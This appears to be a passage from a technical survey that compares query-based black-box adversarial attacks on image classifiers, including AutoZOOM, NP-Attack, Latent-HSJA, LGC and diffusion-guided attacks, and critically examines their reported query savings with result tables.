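*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) used the first design in a score-based attack. The attacker queries x₀ + G(d), where x₀ is the original image and d is the code, and minimises the squared length of the perturbation plus a penalty that falls to zero once the victim returns the target class. Until the first success, the attacker draws one random direction in the latent space at each step and makes two queries. After that, the attacker averages over several directions per step to shrink the perturbation. Using more than four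 directions brought little improvement.

Tu and colleagues also proved a bound on the error of the gradient estimate. When the estimate uses one direction and the best scaling, the bound on the squared error is about four times the squared length of the gradient. An attacker who always guessed zero would have a squared error of only about a quarter of that bound, so the theorem doesn't explain why one direction is enough. A more likely reason is that errors from successive steps partly cancel.

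The attack was tested with two decoders. One comes from an autoencoder trained on unlabelled images from outside the victim model's training set, and the other enlarges a small grid by bilinear interpolation.

The autoencoder learned to rebuild pictures, so it isn't obvious why it should produce good perturbations. Tu and colleagues cite Ian Goodfellow and colleagues' observation that successful perturbations contain a faint pattern resembling the shape of the target class. A decoder that has learned such shapes might produce them from a short code. However, training gives the decoder large sᵢ in directions in which images vary, and it doesn't reward directions that change a classifier's output. In the spanning attack, photographs supplied useful directions, but the attack improved when it left out the directions in which photographs vary most, and a decoder is likely to give those the most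 weight.

The table compares the two decoders in targeted attacks, using the setting that gave the fastest first success. The last two columns show how many queries it took for the perturbation to fall below a fixed size.

| Dataset | Code length as a share of m | First success, resizer | First success, autoencoder | Fixed size, resizer | Fixed size, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25% | 612 | 510 | 4,729 | 4,855 |
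| CIFAR-10 | 6.25% | 624 | 259 | 835 | 991 |
| ImageNet | 1.15% | 14,229 | 13,525 | 15,064 | 14,915 |

The autoencoder needed 58% fewer queries to reach its first success on CIFAR-10 but only 5% fewer on ImageNet, where the test used 50 images, too few to establish a 5% difference. Part of the saving on CIFAR-10 came from larger perturbations, and at a fixed perturbation size the autoencoder did slightly worse. With a lower initial weight on the penalty, it did better at the fixed size too, in one case needing 346 queries against 1,006. Tu and colleagues recommend the resizer for testing robustness because it needs no training.

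The AutoZOOM paper reports that its attack needs at least 93% fewer queries than ZOO, an earlier attack that estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time. On ImageNet, the mean fell from 2.2 million queries to about 14,000, mainly because AutoZOOM estimates the gradient by changing all coordinates at once. Hardly any of the saving comes from the autoencoder, because the ZOO baseline used the same resizer and the same number of dimensions.

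A separate test compared AutoZOOM with a version that had no decoder and searched all m dimensions. The autoencoder reduced queries by 35% to 40% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. If the saving follows the formula ρ²·m/k, the decoder captured about 0.63 of the gradient's length on MNIST and 0.32 on CIFAR-10. A random subspace of the same size would capture 0.5 and 0.25, so the decoders were only slightly better than random. On ImageNet, the full-space version did not succeed within 200,000 queries, so good search directions mattered far more for large images. A resizer provided them nearly as well as a trained network did.

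### Codes for whole images under a norm bound

In the second design, an attacker can keep the perturbation small by decoding an image from the code and then clipping any pixel value that is too far from the original. *Improving Query Efficiency of Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) does this with a neural process, a network that treats an image as a function from pixel positions to colour values. Its encoder reads all positions and values and produces a local code r, with 128 numbers for each colour value, and a global code z, with 128 numbers for the whole image. The decoder predicts each colour value from its position and the two codes.

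NP-Attack applies NES to r, the mean of z, or both. In each round, it adds random noise to the code, decodes the results, projects them into the norm bound, queries the victim for scores, and moves the code towards the changes that lowered the loss. The table gives mean query counts when each colour value could change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. 𝒩Attack, one of the baselines, also uses NES to shift a distribution of images towards adversarial ones, but it treats pixels independently.

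| Attack | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | ImageNet, untargeted | ImageNet, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 857 | 616 | 3,985 | 33,360 |
| 𝒩Attack | 183 | 1,151 | 2,075 | 14,229 |
| Bandits | not tested | not tested | 1,165 | 25,341 |
| NP-Attack on the local code | 94 | 589 | 867 | 8,001 |
| NP-Attack on the global code | 144 | 936 | 1,236 | 11,383 |

All these attacks succeeded on at least 96% of the images. The ImageNet columns report attacks on Inception v3 using 100 images.

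The local code did better, although it has 393,216 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 values, so the saving can't come from a shorter code. According to the layer sizes that Bai and colleagues list, the decoder computes each colour value from its own 128 local numbers. Random noise in r therefore moves every value independently of its neighbours, which doesn't fit the usual explanation that a decoder makes neighbouring pixels change together. The matrix JJᵀ is then diagonal, and the decoder contributes only a weight for each value. Their pictures of attacked digits are consistent with this, since changes to the local code gathered around the digit while changes to the global code spread over the background.

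Other differences between the attacks could also explain the result. NP-Attack starts from the decoder's reconstruction of the image, which already differs slightly from the original, and the attacks use different step sizes. For ImageNet, Bai and colleagues trained the neural process on whole photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, so it learned the structure of scenes, but they applied it to 32 × 32 patches of full-size photographs. They used the victim models' training sets, and training took up to 72 hours on one graphics card.

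AdvFlow also applies NES to codes and projects the decoded images into the norm bound, but its decoder is a normalizing flow. Because a flow is invertible, the original image's code decodes exactly to that image, and the decoder can produce every direction, so k = m and ρ = 1. If the flow weighted all directions equally, the attack would do exactly as well as a search over pixels. It can save queries only if the flow moves the image farthest in directions where the victim's gradient is large.

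*ManiGen* (Liu, Khalil and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to use an autoencoder in an attack that needs almost no information from the victim. The attacker looks for an image that is close to the original in pixels but whose reconstruction by the autoencoder is far from the original's reconstruction. The method assumes that such an image will also fool the classifier. Because the attacker can compute the gradient of its own autoencoder, it only needs to learn from the victim whether the victim's answer is right or wrong. The method fooled undefended classifiers on all 384 test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on 98.5% of those from STL-10, a set of larger photographs. Liu and colleagues report neither query counts nor perturbation sizes, so we can't tell whether the autoencoder saved queries.

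### Searching among generated faces

Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, dropped the norm bound. Their label-only attack, Latent-HSJA, uses StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces realistic 1024 × 1024-pixel faces. Its latent code has 18 blocks of 512 numbers, or 9,216 in total, about 340 times fewer than the picture's colour values.

The attacker starts with a photograph of one person (the source) and a photograph that the victim model classifies as someone else (the target). An encoder converts both into codes. HopSkipJump then runs as usual, except that it moves the target's code towards the source's code and sends decoded pictures to the victim model. The picture keeps the target's label throughout, while its face comes to resemble the source's.

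Na and colleagues tested the attack on a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 307 people. The similarity score in the table comes from a face recognition network. Higher similarity and lower LPIPS are better.

| Queries | Similarity, HopSkipJump | Similarity, Latent-HSJA | LPIPS, HopSkipJump | LPIPS, Latent-HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.538 | 0.665 | 0.313 | 0.164 |
| 1,000 | 0.569 | 0.719 | 0.287 | 0.119 |
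| 3,000 | 0.663 | 0.779 | 0.187 | 0.072 |
| 5,000 | 0.728 | 0.797 | 0.132 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.821 | 0.811 | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| 20,000 | 0.895 | 0.819 | 0.029 | 0.049 |

Latent-HSJA did better on LPIPS with 1,000 queries than HopSkipJump did with 5,000. Latent-HSJA improved little after that, and by 20,000 queries HopSkipJump was ahead on both measures. Searching a linear subspace involves the same trade-off between queries and perturbation size. Na and colleagues suggest searching the latent space first and then pixel space.

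The comparison also favours Latent-HSJA because it leaves out the reconstruction error, which is the difference between a photograph and its decoded version. The scores for HopSkipJump compare the attacked image with the real photograph, while those for Latent-HSJA compare it with G(w), the image decoded from the photograph's code w. Na and colleagues also tested only photographs whose label stayed the same after encoding and decoding.

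Reducing the reconstruction error can make the search worse. Na and colleagues found that a code fitted to a particular photograph by gradient descent can overfit, and that the attack could then fail, so they used a trained encoder instead. Some attacked faces still didn't look right even though their codes were close to the source's, so distance in the latent space is an imperfect measure of how similar two faces look to people.

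With the company's permission, they also tried the attack on a commercial service that recognises more than 10,000 celebrities. Across five pairs of photographs, with about 20,000 queries per pair, similarity averaged 0.694, well below the 0.819 on their own classifier.

### Latent Geometric Chords

An attacker can keep the latent search and avoid most of the reconstruction error by adding only the change in the decoded picture to the original. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, published in May 2026, does this in an attack called LGC. With E as the encoder, each query is

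x₀ + G(z) − G(E(x₀))

with any colour values outside the valid range cut back. If z equals E(x₀), the two decoded images cancel and the query is exactly the original. Suppose that a pixel has the value 0.50, that the decoder rebuilds it as 0.46, and that the changed code gives 0.49. A plain latent attack would send 0.49, which hides a change of +0.03 behind an error of −0.04. LGC sends 0.53. The decoder may still draw the change itself inaccurately, but its error on the original no longer matters.

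LGC takes its search method from CGBA, a label-only attack that Reza and colleagues published in 2023. CGBA starts like HopSkipJump, with a point on the decision boundary and an estimate of the normal there. It then follows a semicircle that runs from the boundary point to the original image and bulges along the normal. Every other point on the arc is closer to the original than the boundary point is. The arc ends at the original, which the victim classifies correctly, so it must cross the boundary even if the boundary is strongly curved.

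If the boundary is flat, the crossing is the boundary point nearest the original. In the earlier example for GeoDA, the original is at (0, 0), the known boundary point is at (1, 2), and the normal is (1, 0). The semicircle has its centre at (0.5, 1) and passes through (1, 0), the nearest boundary point. In LGC's version of the search, the attacker tries directions at 45°, 67.5°, 78.75° and so on from the line between the original and the known boundary point, until one gives the right label. Here, the first try ends at (1.5, 0.5), which has the wrong label, and the second at about (0.85, −0.06), which has the right one. The attacker then repeatedly halves the angle between (1, 2) and the second try, which leads to (1, 0).

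LGC performs these steps on latent codes. It estimates the normal by adding random noise to the code and checking the resulting labels, then searches the semicircle between the boundary code and E(x₀). Each step is therefore guaranteed to bring the attack closer to the original only in the latent space. The change in the image can still grow, because the decoder can turn code changes of the same size into larger image changes in some directions than in others.

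Targeted attacks need a starting code with the target label. LGC subtracts the reconstruction error of the original from an image of the target class and encodes the result. If the victim doesn't give this start the target label, the attacker adjusts the code with up to 50 steps of gradient descent on a classification loss. The description of this step doesn't specify which classifier supplies the loss. The attacker would need either the victim's gradients, which aren't available in the label-only setting, or a surrogate model.

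### Does LGC search 2k dimensions?

The paper attributes part of LGC's efficiency to a larger search space. It correctly proves that if the outputs of the decoder G form a set M of dimension at most k, then the set of all differences G(y) − G(x) has dimension at most 2k. Each difference is determined by two points of M, and subtracting them can't add dimensions.

This doesn't support the claim, because the theorem gives only an upper limit, and the actual dimension may be lower. For example, if M is a flat subspace, all differences lie in the same subspace, and the dimension stays k.

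Second, LGC uses only the differences between generated images and one fixed image, G(E(x₀)). Both of its published algorithms compute E(x₀) once at the start and subtract G(E(x₀)) in every query. The attacker varies only z, so the reachable perturbations are the set M shifted by a fixed amount, which has the same dimension as M. For example, the differences between all pairs of points on the unit circle fill a two-dimensional disc, but the differences between its points and the fixed point (1, 0) form another circle, which is one-dimensional. LGC therefore searches at most k dimensions per image, the same as an attack that sends G(z) directly. The subtraction only moves the search space so that it passes through the original image.

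That shift may still save queries, because a plain latent search has to overcome the reconstruction error before its perturbation can become small. The published test of the subtraction shows only sample images after 10,000 queries, not query counts. The images made without it were blurred and had the wrong colours.

### How many queries LGC saves

The main experiments used an autoencoder trained on ImageNet and 200 images or image pairs per victim. The table gives the mean Euclidean length of the perturbation after 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 queries. CGBA has two variants, and the table shows whichever had the smaller perturbation after 10,000 queries. ViT is a vision transformer, a classifier that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

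| Victim and goal | HopSkipJump | CGBA | LGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, untargeted | 29.0, 15.4, 8.6, 4.7 | 23.0, 18.2, 13.9, 9.5 | 7.3, 3.9, 2.8, 2.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, targeted | 61.9, 49.6, 37.0, 21.6 | 76.5, 68.8, 60.1, 50.4 | 65.9, 41.9, 24.3, 12.8 |
| ViT, ImageNet, untargeted | 28.6, 13.0, 7.5, 4.6 | 13.2, 5.5, 3.0, 1.7 | 11.0, 5.6, 3.9, 3.1 |
| ViT, ImageNet, targeted | 52.2, 34.9, 20.7, 10.7 | 48.6, 33.4, 21.7, 12.9 | 44.2, 23.3, 12.0, 6.3 |
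| ResNet-50, Places365, untargeted | 16.3, 10.9, 8.0, 5.8 | 15.3, 12.3, 9.7, 7.2 | 6.9, 3.9, 2.9, 2.4 |
| ResNet-50, Places365, targeted | 71.6, 56.3, 43.2, 28.4 | 79.3, 73.4, 67.2, 58.1 | 55.6, 31.6, 18.0, 10.2 |
| ViT with adversarial training, untargeted | 23.1, 17.5, 13.9, 11.2 | 10.2, 6.0, 3.8, 2.8 | 7.9, 5.3, 3.8, 3.3 |
| ViT with adversarial training, targeted | 65.7, 60.7, 53.8, 44.7 | 54.2, 42.8, 32.9, 24.6 | 49.8, 34.5, 24.1, 17.1 |

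In targeted attacks on the two undefended ImageNet models, LGC needed somewhat more than 5,000 queries to match HopSkipJump's results with 10,000. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, LGC did better with 2,500 queries than HopSkipJump did with 10,000.

The paper's main claim is that LGC makes the perturbation six times smaller. That figure compares LGC with the weaker variant of CGBA in targeted attacks on ResNet-50, where this variant still had a mean perturbation of 77.9 after 10,000 queries. Compared with HopSkipJump, LGC's perturbation is 1.7 times smaller. CGBA did worse than the older HopSkipJump on several victim models, so the experiment may understate how well CGBA can perform. The researchers also used the same noise level of 0.0002 for CGBA and LGC, although a step of that size may not have the same effect in a code as in an image.

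LGC's advantage, like Latent-HSJA's, shrinks when the query budget is large. In untargeted attacks on the undefended ViT, CGBA caught up with LGC at about 2,500 queries, and by 10,000 its perturbation was little more than half as long as LGC's. In untargeted attacks on VGG-16 with 10,000 queries, both HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT outperformed LGC.

LGC's perturbations change the image's appearance less for their length than CGBA's do. On the undefended ViT at 10,000 queries, LGC's LPIPS was 0.010, while CGBA's was 0.019 even though its perturbation was shorter. According to the abstract, LGC achieves an LPIPS below 0.01 after 5,000 queries, but the untargeted results on ImageNet and Places365 range from 0.010 to 0.019, and the targeted ones from 0.058 to 0.144.

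The autoencoder transferred well to Places365, a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes. In targeted attacks, HopSkipJump's perturbation after 10,000 queries was 2.8 times as long as LGC's, a larger gap than on ImageNet. Scenes are still ordinary photographs, so the result supports the earlier finding for linear subspaces that an attacker doesn't need images from the victim's own dataset.

The same autoencoder also worked on faces. In identity recognition, LGC had an LPIPS of 0.073 after 1,000 queries and 0.003 after 10,000. The paper gives 0.119 and 0.053 for Latent-HSJA, but these figures exactly match those of Na and colleagues, so they probably come from that earlier experiment, which used a different victim model and different test images. The similarity scores may not measure the same thing either, because the paper describes the score as structural similarity, while Na and colleagues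 used a face recognition network. In gender recognition, Latent-HSJA did better at 1,000 queries (0.052 against 0.111), and LGC did better at 3,000 and above.

The choice of autoencoder made little difference on typical images. Replacing the VGG-16 autoencoder with one based on ResNet-50 raised the mean perturbation in targeted attacks on the undefended ViT from 6.3 to 10.9, but raised the median only from 5.6 to 6.2. Most of the increase in the mean therefore came from a minority of hard images.

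Adversarial training made targeted attacks harder: LGC's mean perturbation after 10,000 queries rose from 6.3 to 17.1. LGC still beat the better CGBA variant by a factor of 1.4. For untargeted attacks, CGBA had the smaller mean at 10,000 queries, and the defended ViT was hardly more robust than the undefended one. LGC's mean rose only from 3.1 to 3.3, and its median fell from 2.9 to 1.7.

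## How are diffusion models combined with queries?

An autoencoder or GAN turns a code into an image in one pass. A diffusion model takes many small steps, so the attacker can query the victim model between steps or change the text prompt that guides them. Most diffusion-based black-box attacks are transfer attacks, but a few recent ones use queries.

### From an image to noise and back

A latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion works on the short code z₀ that its encoder makes from an image. Training mixes this code with random noise ε:

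z_t = a_t·z₀ + b_t·ε,  where a_t² + b_t² = 1

The share of noise, b_t, grows with t. A network learns to predict the noise from z_t and a text prompt. Its prediction ε̂ gives an estimate of the clean code, and mixing that estimate with less of the same noise gives the next code:

ẑ₀ = (z_t − b_t·ε̂) / a_t

z_{t−1} = a_{t−1}·ẑ₀ + b_{t−1}·ε̂

For example, suppose one number in the code is z₀ = 1 and its noise is ε = −0.5. At a noise level with a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, the noisy value is 0.5. If the network predicts the noise correctly, the clean estimate is (0.5 + 0.3)/0.8 = 1. At the next level, with a = 0.96 and b = 0.28, the value is 0.82, and the last step returns it to 1.

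These steps involve no randomness, so an attacker can also run them backwards, from a clean image to a noisy code. This process, called inversion, is slightly inaccurate because at each step the network predicts the noise from a less noisy code than the formula requires.

Denoising may remove a change that the attacker makes to the noisy code. Suppose the attacker raises the value in the example from 0.5 to 0.6. If the network still predicts noise of −0.5, the clean estimate rises to 1.125. If it instead predicts −0.33, the clean estimate stays at 1 because denoising removes the whole change.

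### Searching between denoising steps

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, run a score-based search during denoising. They use Stable Diffusion 2.0 with 20 denoising steps and invert the image through only the last five. The attack works as follows:

1. Invert the image, then adjust the representation of the empty prompt until denoising reproduces the original well.
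2. Search for a change to the noisy code that makes the victim err, using at most Q queries. Each query sends the decoded code to the victim, and no entry of the code may move by more than 0.1.
3. Denoise by one step and search again from the new code, with a fresh limit of 0.1. Repeat until all five steps are done.

The attack runs six searches of at most Q queries each, so it uses at most 360 queries with Q = 60, or 720 with Q = 120. Each search stops early if the victim model misclassifies the image, but further denoising may restore the correct label. The attack is unrestricted, meaning that it sets no limit on how much the final pixels can change.

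Chen and colleagues tried six search methods: NES, ZO-SignSGD, Bandits, SignHunter, Square Attack and SimBA. Each works as it does on pixels, except that it changes the code to raise the probability of whichever wrong class is currently most likely.

The attacker needs only a public image generator and the name of the correct class for the prompt, not a surrogate model or training images. The generator can also produce many kinds of images. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* criticises Latent-HSJA, the label-only attack on face codes, for depending on a generator that can produce only one kind of image.

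### Two ways to steer the denoising

Denoising with the correct class as the prompt pulls the image back towards that class, which works against the attack. Chen and colleagues propose two ways to change this.

One is to steer towards the runner-up, the wrong class to which the victim currently gives the highest probability. Let ε(c) be the network's noise prediction for prompt c and ε(∅) its prediction for the empty prompt. The usual denoising step combines the two:

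ε̂ = ε(∅) + w·[ε(correct class) − ε(∅)]

Runner-up guidance adds s·[ε(runner-up) − ε(∅)]. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of log p(class | z_t) is the gradient of log p(z_t | class) minus the gradient of log p(z_t). For an ideal diffusion model, this equals −[ε(class) − ε(∅)]/b_t. The diffusion model thus acts as a classifier whose gradient the attacker can compute without querying the victim. This justification is approximate because the attack has already adjusted the empty prompt to reproduce the original image. Finding the runner-up takes one query per step, or five in total.

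The other method searches for a better prompt. The network receives the prompt as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The attacker nudges this embedding in 60 random directions, computes the clean estimate for each, and queries the victim with the decoded results. One ZO-SignSGD update then moves the embedding slightly in the direction that favours the attack. This takes 61 extra queries per step, which raises the query limit from 360 to 665.

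### Results on eleven victims

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images and eleven victims: five convolutional networks, four vision transformers and two MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention. Chen and colleagues report accuracy after the attack, which is the share of images that the victim still classifies correctly. Accuracy on clean images was 89.4%. The table gives the mean accuracy over all victims, with runner-up guidance at the stronger of its two settings (s = 2.5).

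| Search method | 360 queries | 720 queries | 365 queries, runner-up guidance | 665 queries, prompt search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-SignSGD | 21.3% | 12.1% | 11.7% | 15.4% |
| SignHunter | 22.5% | 14.3% | 13.0% | 13.2% |
| NES | 24.2% | 12.6% | 13.6% | 16.3% |
| Bandits | 26.6% | 16.7% | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| Square Attack | 37.7% | 24.1% | 24.7% | 22.4% |
| SimBA | 79.6% | 70.8% | 65.9% | 55.0% |

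The methods that change every entry of the code in each query did best. SimBA, which changed one entry at a time, failed on most images. A code has thousands of entries, and 720 queries can change at most 720 of them, each by at most 0.1 per search. SimBA can also change many entries at once, as it does when it adds coarse waves to pixels, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this on codes.

Runner-up guidance saved about half the queries. Most searches did about as well with guidance and a limit of 365 queries as they did without it at 720. However, the images became less natural. For ZO-SignSGD, FID rose from 59.6 without guidance at 720 queries to 67.5 with guidance. The weaker setting (s = 1.5) left the attacked model with 14.6% accuracy at 365 queries and raised FID by about three.

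Prompt search raised FID by at most 0.7, but it used nearly as many queries as the unguided attack with Q = 120. With that many queries, NES, ZO-SignSGD and Bandits did better when they used all of them on the code. Only SignHunter, Square Attack and SimBA gained from searching the prompt.

The best transfer attack, APA-GC, reduced accuracy to 17.7% with an FID of 72.0, while ZO-SignSGD reduced it to 12.1% with an FID of 59.6, using 720 queries. Clean images have an FID of 57.8 in this test because the reference statistics come from an earlier study, so it is more useful to compare the increase over clean images, which is 14.2 for APA-GC and 1.8 for ZO-SignSGD.

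The difference in accuracy also varies by victim model. The larger of the two MLP-Mixers had 4.5% accuracy under ZO-SignSGD and 19.5% under APA-GC. ResNet-50 had 10.3% and 12.8%, respectively. Against Swin-B, a vision transformer, APA-GC was slightly more effective.

The comparison is also uneven because APA-GC makes no queries to the victim model, while the other method does. APA-GC's 17.7% is the victim's accuracy averaged over different surrogate models. An attacker with nine queries could try one adversarial image from each of nine surrogates and keep any that worked, which would bring the accuracy below that average.

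### Does searching during denoising save queries?

In its supplement, the paper compares the attack with a simpler version that uses all its queries on the inverted code. The simpler version denoises the code completely before each query. With the same limit of 0.1 and 360 queries, it left ResNet-50 with 34.5% accuracy, compared with 21.8% when the search ran between denoising steps.

However, the search between steps can move the code six times, by up to 0.1 each time. When Chen and colleagues raised the simpler version's limit to 0.15, accuracy was 20.9%, compared with 21.6% for the search between steps, and its FID was slightly better. The simpler version took 46.5 seconds per image, while the search between steps took 10.3. The search between steps therefore mainly saves computing time, because it doesn't have to finish the denoising before each query.

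A test with different numbers of steps supports the same conclusion. With one inverted step and at most 120 queries, ZO-SignSGD reduced mean accuracy on ResNet-50 and ViT-B, a vision transformer, to 45.8%. With five steps and at most 180 queries, it reduced mean accuracy only to 53.9%. A limit of 30 queries per search allows only one update, which moves each entry by 0.05, half the permitted amount. Spreading a small number of queries over more steps can therefore make the attack less effective.

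### What each part contributes

Chen and colleagues also tested each part of the attack separately with ZO-SignSGD. The table gives the victims' accuracy and the mean FID for 60 queries per search.

| Parts of the attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code search only | 20.8% | 24.0% | 59.9 |
| Runner-up guidance only (s = 1.5) | 85.2% | 88.8% | 59.5 |
| Prompt search only | 67.9% | 76.7% | 58.3 |
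| Code search and runner-up guidance | 14.2% | 17.3% | 63.2 |
| Code search and prompt search | 13.9% | 18.7% | 60.5 |

Runner-up guidance alone rarely fooled the victim, but it helped when applied to a code that the search had already changed. Using both kinds of guidance at full strength reduced accuracy to 9.6% and 14.1%, with at most 670 queries and an FID of about 64.

The results were very different in a simplified example in the supplement, where the data come from three overlapping clusters in the plane and the victim is a small network. The code search alone fooled the victim in only 10% of runs, because each denoising step pulled the point back into its own cluster. Prompt search raised this to 49% and runner-up guidance to 100%.

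On photographs, most of the attack's effect came from the code search, so denoising must leave many of the search's changes in place. One possible reason is that the victim misclassifies images that are still typical of the correct class under the diffusion model. Another is that five late denoising steps are too few to remove the changes. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

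### Adversarially trained victims

The attack also worked against four adversarially trained models, three of them versions of Inception v3. ZO-SignSGD lowered their mean accuracy from 83.2% to 15.5% with 360 queries and to 9.6% with 720. APA-GC lowered it to 16.5%. Strong runner-up guidance reduced accuracy further, to 5.5%, with an FID of 67.8.

These defences made little difference to the attack. At 720 queries, the three defended Inception models kept 7.0% to 10.1% accuracy, while the undefended Inception v3 kept 5.3%. Adversarial training usually prepares a model for small pixel changes, and this attack makes larger ones. All four models use early forms of adversarial training, so the results may not hold for models with stronger defences.

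### The same codes with labels only

Chen and colleagues adapted Latent-HSJA to search the inverted diffusion codes and tested it on ResNet-50:

| Attack | Maximum queries | Accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-HSJA | 360 | 37.9% | 67.5 |
| Latent-HSJA | 720 | 39.4% | 66.0 |
| Latent-HSJA | 1,440 | 41.8% | 64.4 |
| Latent-HSJA | 3,600 | 41.3% | 61.6 |
| Latent-HSJA | 7,200 | 45.2% | 60.9 |
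| ZO-SignSGD | 360 | 20.8% | 59.6 |
| ZO-SignSGD | 720 | 10.3% | 59.6 |

Rounding caused Latent-HSJA to get worse with more queries, even though its image keeps a wrong label throughout the search. An ordinary image file stores each colour value in 8 bits, as one of 256 levels, and many of the attacked images returned to their original class when saved this way.

Latent-HSJA's final image lies just beyond the decision boundary. If the boundary is nearly flat, rounding typically moves the image about 0.001 towards or away from it, on a colour scale from 0 to 1. The image may be closer to the boundary than that. If so, rounding would restore the original label in about half of all cases, which is roughly what happened at 7,200 queries.

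An attacker could avoid the problem by rounding every image before sending it, because the victim model's output would then apply to the saved file. The test therefore exaggerates the weakness of the label-only attack. It also compares that attack with one that uses scores, and even a perfectly implemented label-only attack would probably need more queries than the score-based one.

### The missing comparison with pixels

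Neither the paper nor its supplement reports results for the same six searches on pixels. The experiments therefore show that query-based attacks can beat transfer attacks, but not that the diffusion model reduces the number of queries.

A fair comparison would have to allow large pixel changes. The attacked images from ZO-SignSGD have a mean peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of pixel error) of about 23.3. For a 224 × 224 image, this corresponds to a perturbation of Euclidean length roughly 27, more than twice the maximum possible under a limit of 8/255 per colour value.

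Most of this change is probably reconstruction error. SimBA's images differ from the originals by a length of about 23, even though SimBA changed only a small part of each code. A search on pixels has no reconstruction error, so its whole change could go toward fooling the victim.

Results from other papers suggest that the benefit depends on the search method. In the tests of NP-Attack, NES on pixels averaged 3,985 queries against Inception v3 on ImageNet. On diffusion codes, it reduced Inception v3's accuracy to 5.2% with at most 720 queries. Square Attack on pixels averaged 73 queries against ResNet-50 in its designers' test, but on diffusion codes it left ResNet-50 with 38.3% accuracy after at most 360 queries. Only the pixel attacks had to respect a norm bound, and the images and exact victim models also differed, so settling the question would require a direct test.

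### Computing time

On an Nvidia L40 graphics card with ResNet-50 as the victim, ZO-SignSGD took 10.3 seconds per image with at most 360 queries and 12.2 seconds with at most 720. The difference is small, so inverting the image and adjusting the empty prompt probably take most of the time. Runner-up guidance added almost no time, while prompt search raised the total to 22.4 seconds. Latent-HSJA took 50.8 seconds for 360 queries because it finishes the denoising for each candidate. APA-GC took 82.9 seconds, while a simple transfer attack on pixels took 0.09 seconds.

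### Latent Danger Zone

An attacker can also train a diffusion model to produce adversarial images directly. The Conditional Diffusion Model Attack (CDMA, 2024) does this and often succeeds with its first query. *Latent Danger Zone* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, JAD, which works on the codes of a latent diffusion model and needs 50 sampling steps instead of 2,000.

To prepare the training data, the attacker makes adversarial images with the gradients of two surrogate models, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The attacker also maps the image regions that most influence each surrogate, and combines the maps. The generator then learns to remove noise from the codes of the adversarial images. Extra penalties during training concentrate its changes in the regions that influence both surrogates, with the aim of fooling both types of network.

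The table gives results on ImageNet images, with at most 1,000 queries and no colour value changing by more than 16/255. RayS searches over pixels using only the label the target model returns. MCG-Attack combines queries with a surrogate model.

| Victim, untargeted | RayS: success, mean queries | MCG-Attack: success, mean queries | JAD: success, mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.6%, 244 | 96.7%, 32 | 100%, 3.3 |
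| Inception v3 | 91.0%, 237 | 92.0%, 74 | 98.1%, 3.0 |
| Swin-T | 93.9%, 425 | 85.4%, 158 | 95.3%, 16.7 |
| DeiT-B | 73.4%, 448 | 67.6%, 144 | 97.2%, 1.0 |

JAD needed a median of one query against every victim model, so the first image usually worked. This suggests that most of its success comes from transfer. Separate transfer tests support this. With VGG-16 as the only surrogate, JAD's images fooled the victim 76% to 99% of the time, depending on the model.

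The role of the later queries is unclear because the main text and the published algorithm differ. The main text describes a search that generates several candidates at each denoising step, queries the victim with each one, and keeps the best. In the algorithm, the surrogates guide the search, and the attack queries the victim only to check whether each new image works.

The reported query counts fit the algorithm better. When Li and colleagues increased the number of candidates per step from one to ten in a test on CIFAR-10, the mean number of queries fell from 10.7 to about 5.8. If every candidate required a query, even one step would take at least ten. So either the surrogates were used to choose among the candidates or the count leaves out some queries.

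In targeted attacks, JAD reached the chosen class on about 94% of images for the three convolutional victim models, again with a median of one query. But neither the training procedure nor the attack algorithm takes the chosen class as an input, so it's also unclear how the first image could hit one particular class out of 1,000.

The ImageNet comparison leaves out CDMA because Li and colleagues lacked the resources to train it fully. On CIFAR-10, where both methods were fully trained, JAD and CDMA had similar results. Against ResNet-50, JAD succeeded on 99.8% of images with a mean of 2.2 queries, and CDMA on 99.7% with a mean of 4.1. Li and colleagues don't report the computing time per attacked image.

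### Editing images with labels only

Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, search over the noise itself. Their attack, AdvDiffEdit, adds random noise to the image's code and denoises it, so that each draw of noise gives a slightly different version of the picture. In each of up to five rounds, the attacker takes these steps:

1. Draw up to 50 noise vectors, compute the clean estimate for each, and query the victim until one has a wrong label. If none does, try again with more noise.
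2. Use about 50 more queries to adjust this noise vector, keeping only changes that bring the estimate closer to the original while the label stays wrong.
3. Denoise the code completely and query the result. If the label has become correct again, start another round from this new image with less noise.

These settings allow about 500 queries per image, plus any that check the label during denoising. The clean estimate takes one pass through the network, whereas full denoising takes many, so most of the queries require little computing.

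As in the simplified example with three clusters, denoising can undo the attack. Using less noise helps prevent this. According to Wang and Cullina, a wrong label survives denoising if the clean estimate is inside the wrong class and farther from its boundary than from the finished image. With less noise, fewer denoising steps remain, so they assume, without proving it, that the estimate and the finished image are closer together. More noise makes a wrong label easier to find, so the attack starts with more noise and then reduces it.

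Unlike Chen and colleagues, Wang and Cullina compare their attack, AdvDiffEdit, with two attacks that search over pixels, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. They report that AdvDiffEdit leaves fewer visible artefacts at similar query budgets. This comparison is of image quality, whereas both pixel attacks are designed to minimise Euclidean distance, which AdvDiffEdit uses only to refine its noise.

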